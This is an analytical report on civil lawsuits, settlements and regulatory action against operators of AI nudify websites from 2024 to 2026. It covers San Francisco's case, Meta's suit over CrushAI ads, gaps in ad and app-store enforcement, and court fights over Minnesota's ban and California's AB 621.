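# Lawsuits and enforcement actions against nudify website operators, 2024 to 2025, and their results

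## How nudify websites work and why their operators were hard to sue

A nudify service is a website or app that uses artificial intelligence to turn a photograph of a real, clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. The result is usually nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images, real or AI-generated, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. Until August 2024, schools, police and courts dealt mostly with the people who made or passed on such images. That month, the city of San Francisco sued people and companies that own and run the services. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sued in Hong Kong in 2025, and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, acted later that year.

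### From an open model to a paid picture

Nudify technology came from general-purpose image generators, which developers train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Several developers have released their models openly, so anyone can download a copy and train it further. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties*, which opened the city's lawsuit, describes how other people trained copies on pornography until the models could keep the face in a photograph and replace the clothed body with an invented nude one. Some developers later built safeguards into new releases, but the older versions and the copies trained on pornography still circulate.

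An operator puts such a model behind a web page with an upload button, so the visitor needs no skill. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) went through 20 popular sites screen by screen in July 2024, as a new customer would. The University of Florida (2026), where several of the team work, describes the product as a nude or sexualized image made from a single photo in under 30 seconds for a few cents. Nineteen of the 20 sites specialized in undressing women, and half offered to show the person in a sexual act. Only half mentioned that users should have the pictured person's consent, and fewer asked users to confirm it. For ethical reasons, the researchers uploaded no photographs, so they recorded what the sites advertised but did not test whether the sites delivered it.

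For *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026), Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist. No site refused the picture for its content, and six showed a nude result for free. Checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent appeared to be the sites' main safeguard.

Nudify sites use free images to sell paid ones. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed 181 sites for *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) and found that they typically offer one to five free images, then sell credits at roughly 10 to 50 US cents an image or subscriptions at $10 to $20 a month. The larger sites also pay commission to outsiders who bring in customers. One claims to have paid out more than $2.6 million in commission, at rates of up to 40 percent; if that is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million. Five of the 20 sites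 that Gibson and colleagues examined let their highest-paying customers connect their own software to the service, so one operator's site can run on another operator's model.

### Suppliers, traffic and income

Every nudify website operator relies on other companies, called intermediaries, most of which are ordinary, well-known firms. A site needs a domain name from a registrar, a company to host it, a way to take payment, usually a sign-in button from a large platform, and advertising or search results to bring in visitors.

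In July 2025, eleven months after San Francisco filed suit, Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reviewed 85 nudify websites by hand and inspected their source code for *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025), a study with the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos as lead author. Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 let users sign in with Google. Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, directly or through an intermediary.

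The two men estimated traffic and income using data from several outside services, not any operator's books. They concluded that the trade may be worth up to $36 million a year, and believed this to be the first estimate of its overall turnover. The figure is an upper estimate for websites only, and seven of the 85 sites were no longer online. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), an academic map of the technologies behind AI-generated NCII, cites it as "over $36 million", which wrongly makes it a minimum. It is safer to say only that the trade takes in millions of dollars a year, perhaps tens of millions.

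Several newer counts of traffic exist, among them one that Indicator published in late 2025.

| Period | Sites counted | Traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 16 | over 200 million visits, about 33 million a month | San Francisco City Attorney |
| October 2025 | 10 | over 10 million visits | Indicator |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors a month | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
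| October 2026 | 10 | over 38 million visits | Mantzarlis |

These rows can't be read as a trend because each team chose its own list of sites, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also counted face-swap and image-editing sites that lack safeguards against sexual pictures of real people. Only the October 2025 count includes a comparison over time, with traffic 4 percent higher than six months before. It is therefore unclear from these counts whether the trade has grown much since 2024, though they do show that it has not collapsed.

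The suppliers had hardly changed either. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of the 181 sites it studied used Cloudflare and that the registrar Namecheap had registered 65 of the domain names. It saw no evidence that the mainstream companies knew what they were serving. It also cautioned that a card company's logo on a page does not prove that the company handles the payments. Among 28 sites it examined more closely, it found card payments that ran through cryptocurrency firms, which makes the merchant harder for a card company to spot and cut off. The maker of a service called CrushAI allegedly bought ads on Meta's platforms, but display ads brought only 2.7 percent of visits to the ten busiest sites. Search engines brought 25 percent, and more than half of the visitors went straight to the address.

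Dependence on a few suppliers makes nudify services vulnerable in theory. Ding and colleagues report that MrDeepFakes, a sexual-deepfake sharing site with more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after a single unnamed supplier withdrew its service. However, that site also lost its data. A nudify service that still has its model and software can quickly move to another host, so the Institute for Strategic Dialogue expects one-off takedown requests to achieve little unless suppliers act together.

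### The pupils in Beverly Hills

In February 2024, fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade girls, aged about 13 to 14, circulated at a middle school in Beverly Hills, California. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit*, reported that five eighth-graders had put the girls' faces onto AI-generated bodies and shared the results, and all five were expelled. The newspaper did not link the images to a particular service. David Chiu, San Francisco's City Attorney, said his office had seen similar incidents at other schools in California, Washington and New Jersey, and that some victims of such images had become suicidal.

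Estimates of how common this is come from surveys. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) cites a survey commissioned by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, which found that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been the target of a deepfake nude. In some of those countries, the rate was one child in 25. The total must be a projection from a sample. It also relies on children's own reports, and a child may never learn that a classmate has made such a picture.

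### Why a victim could rarely sue an operator

To sue the maker of the tool, a victim has to know which tool was used. Yvonne Meré, Chiu's chief deputy, told the Los Angeles Times that the images "don't have any unique or identifying marks that link you back to websites". Unless the user confesses or the police search his phone or computer, the victim can't tell which of dozens of sites made the image.

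A victim who identifies the site still has to find its owner. Public registration records hid the owner's identity for 144 of the 181 domains in a survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Where company names appeared, usually in a footer or the terms of service, they led to places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. The institute identified 14 companies and could not place any of them in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership. One of the busiest services had registrations in both England and Belize and put its terms under Estonian law. It used one company to collect the money and another to provide the service, so a victim who sued the wrong one might win and still collect nothing.

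Separate brands can also hide a common owner. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced four of the largest sites to one loosely affiliated network, but only after its journalists had worked through a complicated set of domains and payment channels. *Boys are taking images of female classmates and using AI to deepfake* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2024) reports that one service, when contacted by the Associated Press, said its "CEO is based and moves throughout the USA" but declined to offer any proof.

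Many operators are based outside the United States. The defendants named in San Francisco's lawsuit included companies from Britain and Estonia, one of them with an address in Serbia. An American court can rule against a foreign company, but enforcing the ruling usually requires help from a court where the company has staff or money, and few families of a 13-year-old victim can afford to pursue that.

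### What the law reached

Users were far easier to hold accountable than operators. In Almendralejo, a town in southern Spain where boys had made fake nudes of their classmates in 2023, a juvenile court sentenced 15 of them to a year of probation. The app they had used was still online when O'Brien and Hadero wrote about the sentences. By then, the European Commission had told a Spanish member of the European Parliament that the app "does not appear" to fall under the EU's new online safety rules, because the platform was not big enough.

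American state laws also focused on individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that the great majority target people who create, solicit or share the images, while only five (7.9 percent) explicitly target technology companies. Of those five, the California and New York laws cover the websites where images appear. The other three, in Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas, cover the tools, but they all date from 2025, too late for San Francisco to use as models in August 2024. Minnesota went further in May 2026 and banned anyone who owns or controls a website or app from letting users nudify pictures with it.

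A 2022 federal law lets victims sue over intimate images, but they can sue only the person who disclosed the image. The Congressional Research Service, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), considers it unsettled whether that law covers AI fakes.

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) became law on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish online an intimate picture of an identifiable person, including a "digital forgery", a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that she did not consent to its publication, that she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in public or commercially, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher either meant to harm her or did so. If it shows a minor, they must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse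 someone. The maximum prison term is two years for a picture of an adult and three for a picture of a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts, or that deal in NCII as a regular business, to remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

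None of these provisions makes it an offense to create a fake or sell the means of creating one. A nudify service arguably makes NCII available in the regular course of its trade, which would make it a covered platform, but it would then only have to take down published pictures on request. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress did not define "publish" in the criminal part of the Act, and that a court could decide that sending a picture to one other person does not count. On that reading, an operator who returns a fake only to the customer who ordered it has not published it. Ding and colleagues therefore see the Act as a law about distribution channels, a small part of their map.

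### Suing someone who may never appear

American courts allow a plaintiff to sue before she knows the defendant's name. She can name a "Doe" defendant as a placeholder and substitute the real name when she finds it, for instance by using a subpoena to compel a hosting or payment company to hand over records. San Francisco's complaint lists 50 Doe defendants. But a case cannot get far against any defendant until that defendant has been served, which means the court papers have been delivered by a method the law accepts. Service can take months when the only known address is a mail drop in another country.

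Plaintiffs in these cases mainly want an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. If a defendant receives formal notice and does not respond, the court can enter a default judgment without a trial, and that judgment can include an injunction. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told O'Brien and Hadero in August 2024 that Chiu faced "an uphill battle" because so many defendants were outside the United States. But she said he might still win a default judgment, which could bring orders affecting registrars, web hosts and payment processors. These orders would in effect close the sites "even if their owners never appear in the litigation".

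## San Francisco's lawsuit against the operators, August 2024 to 2026

San Francisco's case began with an article about teenage girls and AI-generated pornography. Chiu told Mantzarlis that a couple of his senior litigators, both mothers of teenage daughters, read it one weekend and texted him to ask whether they could investigate. Meré, his deputy, gave NBC Bay Area a similar account. When her own daughter was 15, she read about a mother and her 15-year-old daughter who knew that a nude image of the girl was circulating but could not get it back or find out who had made it.

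Chiu said his office was surprised that nobody had gone after these sites before. One reason may be that few public lawyers had the legal authority to do so. According to the NBC report, San Francisco is one of fewer than ten local governments that can sue businesses under California's Unfair Competition Law.

### From 16 sites to 22

The city announced the suit, *People of the State of California v. Sol Ecom, Inc.* (case CGC-24-617237), on 15 August 2024. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) describes the targets as 16 of the world's most-visited nudify sites, which had drawn over 200 million visits in six months. The city named five companies and one man. It did not know who owned six of the 16 sites, so it sued their owners as Doe defendants.

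Seven months later, Chiu's office had identified the operators. It had contacted companies that the sites relied on, such as payment firms, and Chiu said in ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* that it had "unmasked a number of individuals and corporations". The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025), filed on 10 March 2025, lists ten defendants and 22 sites. The table combines that list with Chiu's February 2026 update to Mantzarlis. The city's claims about who owns each site are allegations.

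| Defendant | Location | Sites | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briver LLC | New Mexico | 2 | settled |
| Richard Tang | Illinois | 1 | settled |
| Itai Tech Ltd. | England | 5 | default judgment expected |
| Defirex OÜ | Estonia | 1 | default judgment expected |
| CodeBionic Labs OÜ | Estonia | 1 | default judgment expected |
| Gaofan Xu | China | 2 | not yet served |
| Sol Ecom, Inc. | California | 7 | unclear |
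| Augustin Gribinets | Estonia | 1 | unclear |
| Artem and Bakhadyr Ashirbekov | Spain | 2 | unclear |

The city links six of Sol Ecom's seven sites to the company only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. Those six include the ClothOff sites, which are also the subject of a victim's private lawsuit.

### How the city can sue without a victim

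The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". Because this covers any "unlawful" practice, the city can sue a business under it for breaking another law in the course of its trade, even if that other law leaves enforcement to victims or criminal prosecutors.

The city relies on four laws in its claims against all ten defendants. One is a California statute on creating and intentionally disclosing sexually explicit images of people who have not consented. Two more California statutes, one civil and one criminal, forbid intentionally distributing pictures of a person's intimate body parts without consent. The fourth is the 2022 federal law on disclosing intimate images, under which normally only the person depicted can sue.

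Because the city sues on behalf of the people of California, it does not need a named victim or have to trace any picture to a particular site. Meré had told the Los Angeles Times that victims could not trace pictures this way. The city can build its case on how a site works and what its operator advertises. But the suit seeks penalties for the government and no compensation for victims.

All four borrowed laws cover disclosing or distributing an image, and usually the user is the one who passes a fake nude around. The city therefore alleges that operators distribute the image themselves when they deliver it to the customer, and that they aid and abet customers who spread it further. A judge might decide that delivery to the customer alone does not count as disclosure or distribution, just as it might not count as "publishing" under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. To prove aiding and abetting, the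 city must show that operators knowingly helped.

As a fallback that doesn't depend on a violation of another law, the city argues that making these images is "unfair" in itself because it offends public policy and does far more harm than good. This claim covers creating an image even if nobody shares it, but its success would depend more on the judge because "unfair" is a much vaguer standard than a specific offense.

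### Pictures of minors and the consent notices

The city makes a separate claim against six defendants whose sites allegedly accepted photographs of girls under 18: Briver, Gribinets, the two Ashirbekovs, Tang and Xu. It says they failed to use available technology for detecting pictures of minors. The city made the same allegation about one of Itai Tech's sites in August 2024 but dropped it from the later complaint.

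For this claim the city relies on 13 further provisions, four from California law and nine from federal law, on obscenity and child sexual abuse material. Several also forbid producing or possessing such images, so the city depends less here on showing that anyone shared one. But most require the defendant to have acted knowingly, and an operator could argue that failing to install a filter is different from knowing that a given photograph showed a child.

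Most of the defendants' sites told users to get consent from the person in the picture. The city calls these notices empty because the operators allegedly accepted any picture without checking for consent, and because their advertising contradicted the notices. Briver's sites offered to "nudify anyone", and Gribinets allegedly promoted his as a way to get a woman's nudes without wasting time on dates. Such slogans matter legally because they help show that an operator knew why customers wanted the service.

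### Asking the court to bind the suppliers

The city wants an injunction that closes every site the defendants run that can make NCII of identifiable people. It also wants the injunction to require companies it has not sued to stop helping the sites once they receive notice of it. This would apply to any domain registrar, domain registry (which manages a whole ending such as .com), web host, payment processor or sign-in provider.

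This is the kind of order Pfefferkorn had in mind, and it is open to challenge. American courts generally bind outsiders to an injunction only when they act together with the defendant, and a registrar that automatically sold one domain name among millions could argue that it did not.

Some domain companies helped take sites down without being ordered to. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) credits "certain domain registrars and registries" with cooperating but does not name them. The city has since put pressure on app stores too, sending Apple and Google letters about 13 apps, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026).

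### Two settlements and three expected defaults

Briver settled first. On 30 May 2025 the San Francisco Superior Court approved a stipulated judgment, whose terms both sides had agreed to. Briver must pay $100,000 in civil penalties, and neither the company nor its owners may ever again operate a website that creates nonconsensual deepfake pornography. The ban on the owners matters because a ban on the company alone would let them start another company.

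Tang had settled by February 2026, though the terms are unclear. At that time, Chiu expected default judgments against at least Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs, but it is unclear whether the court has entered them. Britain's online safety regulator has separately fined Itai Tech.

According to Chiu, the city had served eight of the ten defendants. Of those, two had settled, three faced default, and three had no known result. The city had still not served Xu 11 months after naming him.

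The defendants' location seems to have affected the outcome. Both defendants who settled were in the United States, where a California judgment is fairly easy to enforce, while the three companies facing default were in England and Estonia.

Fortune (2024) quoted Emily Slifer of Thorn, an organization that fights the sexual exploitation of children, as saying that the suit "has the potential to set legal precedent in this area". These results have not set one, because a settlement decides no disputed question of law and in a default case nobody appears to argue the other side.

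### Ten, 11 or 15 sites closed

The city's counts of closed sites don't match. In early 2025, Meré told NBC Bay Area that 11 were "no longer in existence". In its March 2025 complaint, the city listed 15 of the 22 sites as apparently no longer accessible. In June it announced that 10 were "offline or no longer accessible in California", and in February 2026 Chiu said that 11 of the original targets had shut down, "at least in California".

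The figure of 15 is higher because it comes from a longer list. The sites' names are blacked out in the public copy of the 2024 complaint, but the number of sites per owner suggests that five of the six later additions were more addresses attributed to Sol Ecom. All five were gone by March 2025. Without them, the count is ten of the original 16. One site closing or reopening between counts could explain the difference between ten and 11.

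Some operators may have blocked only visitors from California, and the city's totals count those sites together with sites that went offline altogether. The safest reading is that about two-thirds of the original 16 sites could no longer be reached from California, and that an unknown share of those had closed everywhere.

The city said it wanted an injunction even against operators whose sites were already offline, because those sites could return under other names. It alleges that in or after May 2024 the Ashirbekovs moved the undressing feature of one site to a new one and assured customers that "everything's staying the same".

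### What $100,000 amounts to

The city asked for $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, Briver's $100,000 covers 40 violations.

The true number is unknown, but the traffic gives some sense of scale. According to the original complaint by the San Francisco City Attorney, Briver's two sites had about 4.85 million and 670,000 visits in the first half of 2024, or roughly 5.5 million together. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one visit in a thousand led to a violation:

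5,520,000 visits ÷ 1,000 = 5,520 violations

5,520 violations × $2,500 = $13.8 million

On that assumption, Briver paid less than 1 percent of what the city could have sought. But the rate of one in a thousand is invented, and a court would first have to decide whether to count violations by image, person shown, customer or something else. It would probably also consider how much the company could pay.

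$100,000 is still a significant cost for a small operator. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that sites typically charge 10 to 50 cents an image, so a site would need to sell between 200,000 and a million images to take in that much. For one of the largest services, it would be a modest expense, and the permanent ban would do more damage to the business.

### Tang's defense

Before settling, Tang declined to shut down his service, called the tool protected speech and invoked Section 230, according to Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*, a short summary of other outlets' reporting. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of content that someone else provided.

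The summary only outlines his argument, but a good lawyer could develop it. A nudify service does nothing until a user uploads a photograph and asks for a change. On this view, the operator offers a general tool, much as the maker of photo-editing software does, and the user is responsible for the result. The software can also alter pictures of the user, a consenting adult or someone who does not exist. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects much sexual expression between adults, including expression that most people find offensive. If the harm comes from showing a fake to others, the state can punish the person who shows it and leave the tool alone. The city's request gives this argument some force, because an order against any site "capable of" making such images could also cover a general image editor.

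The reply to the Section 230 argument is that the law protects a website only for content that comes from somebody else. A service that helps create the content is responsible for its own contribution. Here the user supplies a picture of a clothed person and the site supplies the nude body, which is what makes the image unlawful. The city drafted its complaint to fit this argument, saying of site after site that it "will create a fake nude image". Writing in a personal capacity, David Louk, a deputy city attorney who worked on the case, similarly distinguishes sites that generate these images from platforms that only host them. Louk observes in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (2026) that the law has generally shielded the hosts.

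That reply seems strong, at least for a site that sells little else. The free speech argument is harder to dismiss. The Constitution does not protect obscenity or child sexual abuse material, but not every fake nude of an adult is legally obscene. The city would have to persuade a court that the lack of consent and the harm to the person shown justify closing the service that makes the picture. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported that legal experts expected the litigation to bring wider First Amendment challenges. Tang settled, so his part of the case will not test either defense at trial.

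### The free speech question in Minnesota

The closest thing to a test has come from a much larger company, Elon Musk's xAI, which sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on nudification. State lawmakers had passed the ban by 197 votes to 1. It covers any realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

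xAI makes Grok, a chatbot with an image generator. Journalists and regulators documented in early 2026 that users could undress real people with it, as Louk recounts. The company maintains that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against this and has begun suing users who it says got around them. It is therefore in a different position from an operator whose whole business is fake nudes, and it can more easily argue that the ban catches legitimate expression.

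xAI argues that Minnesota's law restricts speech based on its content and is far too broad. TechSpot reports that, according to xAI, the ban might cover images of shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear. xAI also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 forbidden images could owe $50 billion. Minnesota responded that xAI was challenging the whole law before anyone had enforced it. The state's Attorney General argued that such a challenge should fail unless the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its constitutional ones, and that xAI had in effect conceded that the law has many constitutional uses.

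On 31 July, federal trial judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request for an emergency order blocking Minnesota's law because the company had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to ask. The ban took effect the next day. On 4 September he refused a longer injunction, writing that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide who was right in either ruling. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case, MPR News (2026) reported. Days later he also declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*.

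On 2 October 2026 the Eighth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Minnesota and six other states, disagreed with him about the suspension and granted xAI an injunction for as long as the appeal lasts. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. Courts usually grant such relief only to a party with a reasonable chance of winning, so the order is a mildly encouraging sign for xAI. But the judges may have been thinking of the size of the penalties, the breadth of the wording or something else, and their order does not bind a California court.

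It is also unclear whether the appeals court's injunction protects anyone other than xAI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* of July records that xAI had asked the trial judge to bar enforcement only against itself, though news reports describe the whole law as on hold. If the injunction covers only xAI, Minnesota can still use the ban against ordinary nudify websites while xAI's appeal continues.

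## Meta's CrushAI lawsuit and later pressure on ads, app stores and domain names

Meta sued the operator of CrushAI over how it advertised, while San Francisco sued operators over what their services do to the people in the pictures. CrushAI was a network of nudify websites that also made fake videos of people undressing. Most of its visitors reportedly came from Facebook and Instagram.

### The ads that kept coming back

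Mantzarlis had followed the network for more than a year before Meta went to court. In January 2025, Faked Up, the newsletter he wrote at the time, and the technology news site 404 Media reported that CrushAI had run thousands of ads on Meta's platforms. About 90 percent of CrushAI's traffic came from those platforms, according to *Meta sues Joy Timeline HK over alleged abuse of ad rules* (Duffy, 2025). The busiest nudify sites get few of their visitors from display ads, so losing access to Meta's platforms would hurt CrushAI far more than most of its competitors.

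The network got past Meta's reviewers partly because of its size. Mantzarlis wrote in Indicator that he had seen it use dozens of domains and hundreds of advertiser accounts. Ads for nudify services also tend to avoid full nudity, or to hide a few nude frames in a longer video, which makes them harder for software to detect. But some of the CrushAI ads that Meta missed stated their purpose openly. One caption quoted in Meta's complaint offered to "erase any clothes on girls".

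After the January reports, Senator Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask "how Meta allowed this to happen". Representative Debbie Dingell also quoted Mantzarlis's work in a letter to technology executives. In early June CBS News found hundreds more ads for nudify apps on Meta's platforms, some with sexualized pictures of celebrities. Meta said it had removed those ads, deleted the pages behind them and blocked the web addresses, and it filed its lawsuit within days.

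### A suit about advertising rules

On 12 June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited in Hong Kong, which it says is the company behind CrushAI. Duffy reports that Meta accuses the company of running more than 87,000 ads that broke its rules. Joy Timeline allegedly bought the ads through at least 170 business accounts, and they appeared on over 135 Facebook pages managed by more than 55 users. The ads mainly targeted people in the United States, Canada, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom.

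Before June 2025, Indicator had identified more than ten thousand Meta ads for nudify tools of all kinds, according to its article *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*. Meta attributed 87,000 ads to one advertiser. If Meta's figure is right, outside researchers had seen only a small part of the problem, and later counts by outsiders are best read as minimums.

Meta alleges that Joy Timeline broke its advertising rules and kept evading its ad review after Meta had removed the ads. This suggests a claim for breach of contract, because advertisers agree to Meta's terms, but Meta does not name the legal ground in its announcement, *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps*. It says it sued "to prevent them from advertising CrushAI apps on Meta platforms".

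A woman suing because someone had put her photograph through CrushAI would first have to show that this service made the fake, which victims can rarely do. If she succeeded, she could ask for damages and an order against making more such images. Meta does not have to identify a victim or prove where an image came from. Most of its evidence should be in its own advertising records, and because it sued where Joy Timeline is based, it avoids having to enforce a foreign judgment.

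Meta's suit can achieve much less than the injunction that the San Francisco City Attorney obtained against Briver, which bars the company and its owners from running any nudify website. Even if Meta wins everything it has said it wants, Joy Timeline can keep CrushAI online and advertise it elsewhere. A court order would still be stronger than another account ban, because a company that defies a court risks punishment for contempt.

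No ruling from the Hong Kong court is publicly known as of December 2026. When Meta sued, Joy Timeline did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Sues Hong Kong Firm in Crackdown on Deepfake Nude Apps* (2025). Any fall in CrushAI's advertising since then could be due to Meta's own enforcement just as easily as to the lawsuit.

### What Meta changed, and what still got through

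When Meta announced the suit, it also said it had built a detector meant to catch nudify ads even when they contain no nudity, and that it was using matching software to find copies of ads it had already removed. Its investigators had broken up four networks of accounts since the start of the year. Since late March, it had given other technology companies more than 3,800 web addresses of nudify services through Lantern, an industry program for sharing data on child sexual exploitation.

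While writing about the announcement, Mantzarlis quickly found 13 live ads for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other nudify services. Meta removed them after he reported them. He had searched the day before Meta filed its suit, so his finding is evidence that the older system worked poorly but is little help in judging the new measures.

In the months after the announcement, Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found more than 4,000 new nudify ads on Meta's platforms. Indicator's longer audit in September 2026, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, counted 11,336 since February, all for websites that promised to undress people in photographs or put them into explicit videos. Meta had eventually removed 85.7 percent of these ads and taken no action on the other 1,616.

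Even with that removal rate, an ad can reach many people before Meta takes it down. More damaging for Meta, 5,909 of the ads, slightly over half, promoted domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to the company. Meta told Indicator that the findings were another case of criminals adapting their tactics to get around moderation, and that it would review the ads. That explanation is plausible for new domains and accounts, but much weaker for those already reported to Meta.

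The Tech Transparency Project, a research arm of the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, reported in September 2026 that Meta had failed to detect 332 ads containing child sexual abuse material that year. Many promoted nudify apps, and some used photographs of real children, according to Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026). Meta took days to remove the ads.

### An authorized agency and the money from ads

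The Tech Transparency Project had already traced thousands of nudify ads to GatherOne, a Beijing-based business partner of Meta. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so Chinese companies that want to reach foreign customers on those platforms buy nearly all their ads through GatherOne and ten other agencies that Meta has chosen.

Tech Transparency Project's *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*, published in July 2026, drew on Meta's public ad library and the European Union's requirement that platforms disclose who paid for an ad. It identified 210 Facebook pages that named GatherOne or its Hong Kong company. Together these pages had run about 30,800 ads for face-swap and other AI apps. After testing the apps that could still be downloaded, Tech Transparency Project confirmed that 43 of the pages had run more than 7,600 ads for apps that could put a real woman's face on a naked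 or bikini-clad body, or into a pornographic video.

The true number may well be higher, because the researchers looked only at ads shown in the EU and tried only the apps' free features, and some of the advertised apps had already left the app stores. But their definition includes apps that produce bikini pictures, which not every law on fake nudes would cover.

GatherOne can't account for most nudify advertising on Meta, however. Only about 40 of the 11,336 ads in Indicator's later audit appeared to be connected to the agency, judging by similar names.

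Katie Paul, the Tech Transparency Project's director, accuses Meta of giving GatherOne "a free pass" because the business is so valuable. *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (Purnell, 2026) reports that Meta made $18.4 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, about 11 percent of its revenue. Reuters, citing internal Meta documents, reported that the company attributed about 19 percent of that money to ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It also reported that Meta does not act immediately when its software flags an ad from one of the Chinese agencies. Meta disputed the report's accuracy.

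Meta says it takes "aggressive steps" against nudify ads and that advertisers who break the rules risk canceled ads, financial penalties and closed accounts. It removed ads from 179 of the 210 pages, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising afterward. In January 2026, GatherOne won four awards at a Meta event for its agencies. GatherOne says it complies with Meta's policies. After Bloomberg contacted it, the agency stopped opening new advertising accounts for nudify and face-swap services.

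None of this proves that Meta chose to let nudify ads through for the money. The 19 percent figure covers every kind of banned ad, and nudify services may account for a tiny share. Still, Paul has a point that removing an ad late costs Meta little, because by then the ad has "reached users, and padded the company's revenue". Meta has accused Joy Timeline of abusing its advertising system but has not said how much Meta earned from the 87,000 ads.

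### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

When Meta announced its suit, it pointed out that nudify apps were also available in app stores. Two Tech Transparency Project investigations, in January and April 2026, found around 100 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could make nudified images. In April, the group also reported that both companies ran ads for such apps in their stores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). In May, 55 civil society groups, including the privacy organization EPIC, asked state attorneys general to take legal action against the two companies (EPIC, 2026).

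San Francisco acted first when Chiu sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters, formal demands that can precede a lawsuit, on 16 July 2026. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that the letters covered eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's. Most were advertised as face-swapping tools, but city investigators found that they could also put a person's face on explicit images or generate fake nudes.

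Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal images because they host the apps, process the payments and keep a share. He wanted them to remove the apps, stop handling payments for the developers and check regularly for replacements. They had 28 days to explain how they would comply.

### Whom California's new law reaches

Chiu could make this demand because California had changed its law after he sued the website operators. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), known as AB 621, rewrote the state's civil statute on sexually explicit deepfakes and took effect on 1 January 2026.

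AB 621 applies to operators of websites, apps and other services whose "primary purpose" is to create digitized sexually explicit material. It closes two of the gaps in the law that San Francisco had to overcome by argument in 2024. Operators now count as both creating and intentionally disclosing the images, so a prosecutor no longer has to show that delivering a fake to the customer counts as disclosure. Courts must also presume that the operator knew the person had not consented unless the operator produces that person's express written consent, and a notice telling users to get permission is not a defense.

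Lawmakers also said that the provisions on these services only clarify existing law. That helps the city's older case, though a court could disagree.

The law also applies to companies that keep a nudify service running. A public prosecutor or a person shown in an image can send such a company evidence that it is supporting an illegal service. If the company does not take all necessary steps to stop within 30 days, the court presumes that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the violations. Internet access providers are exempt when they only carry the traffic.

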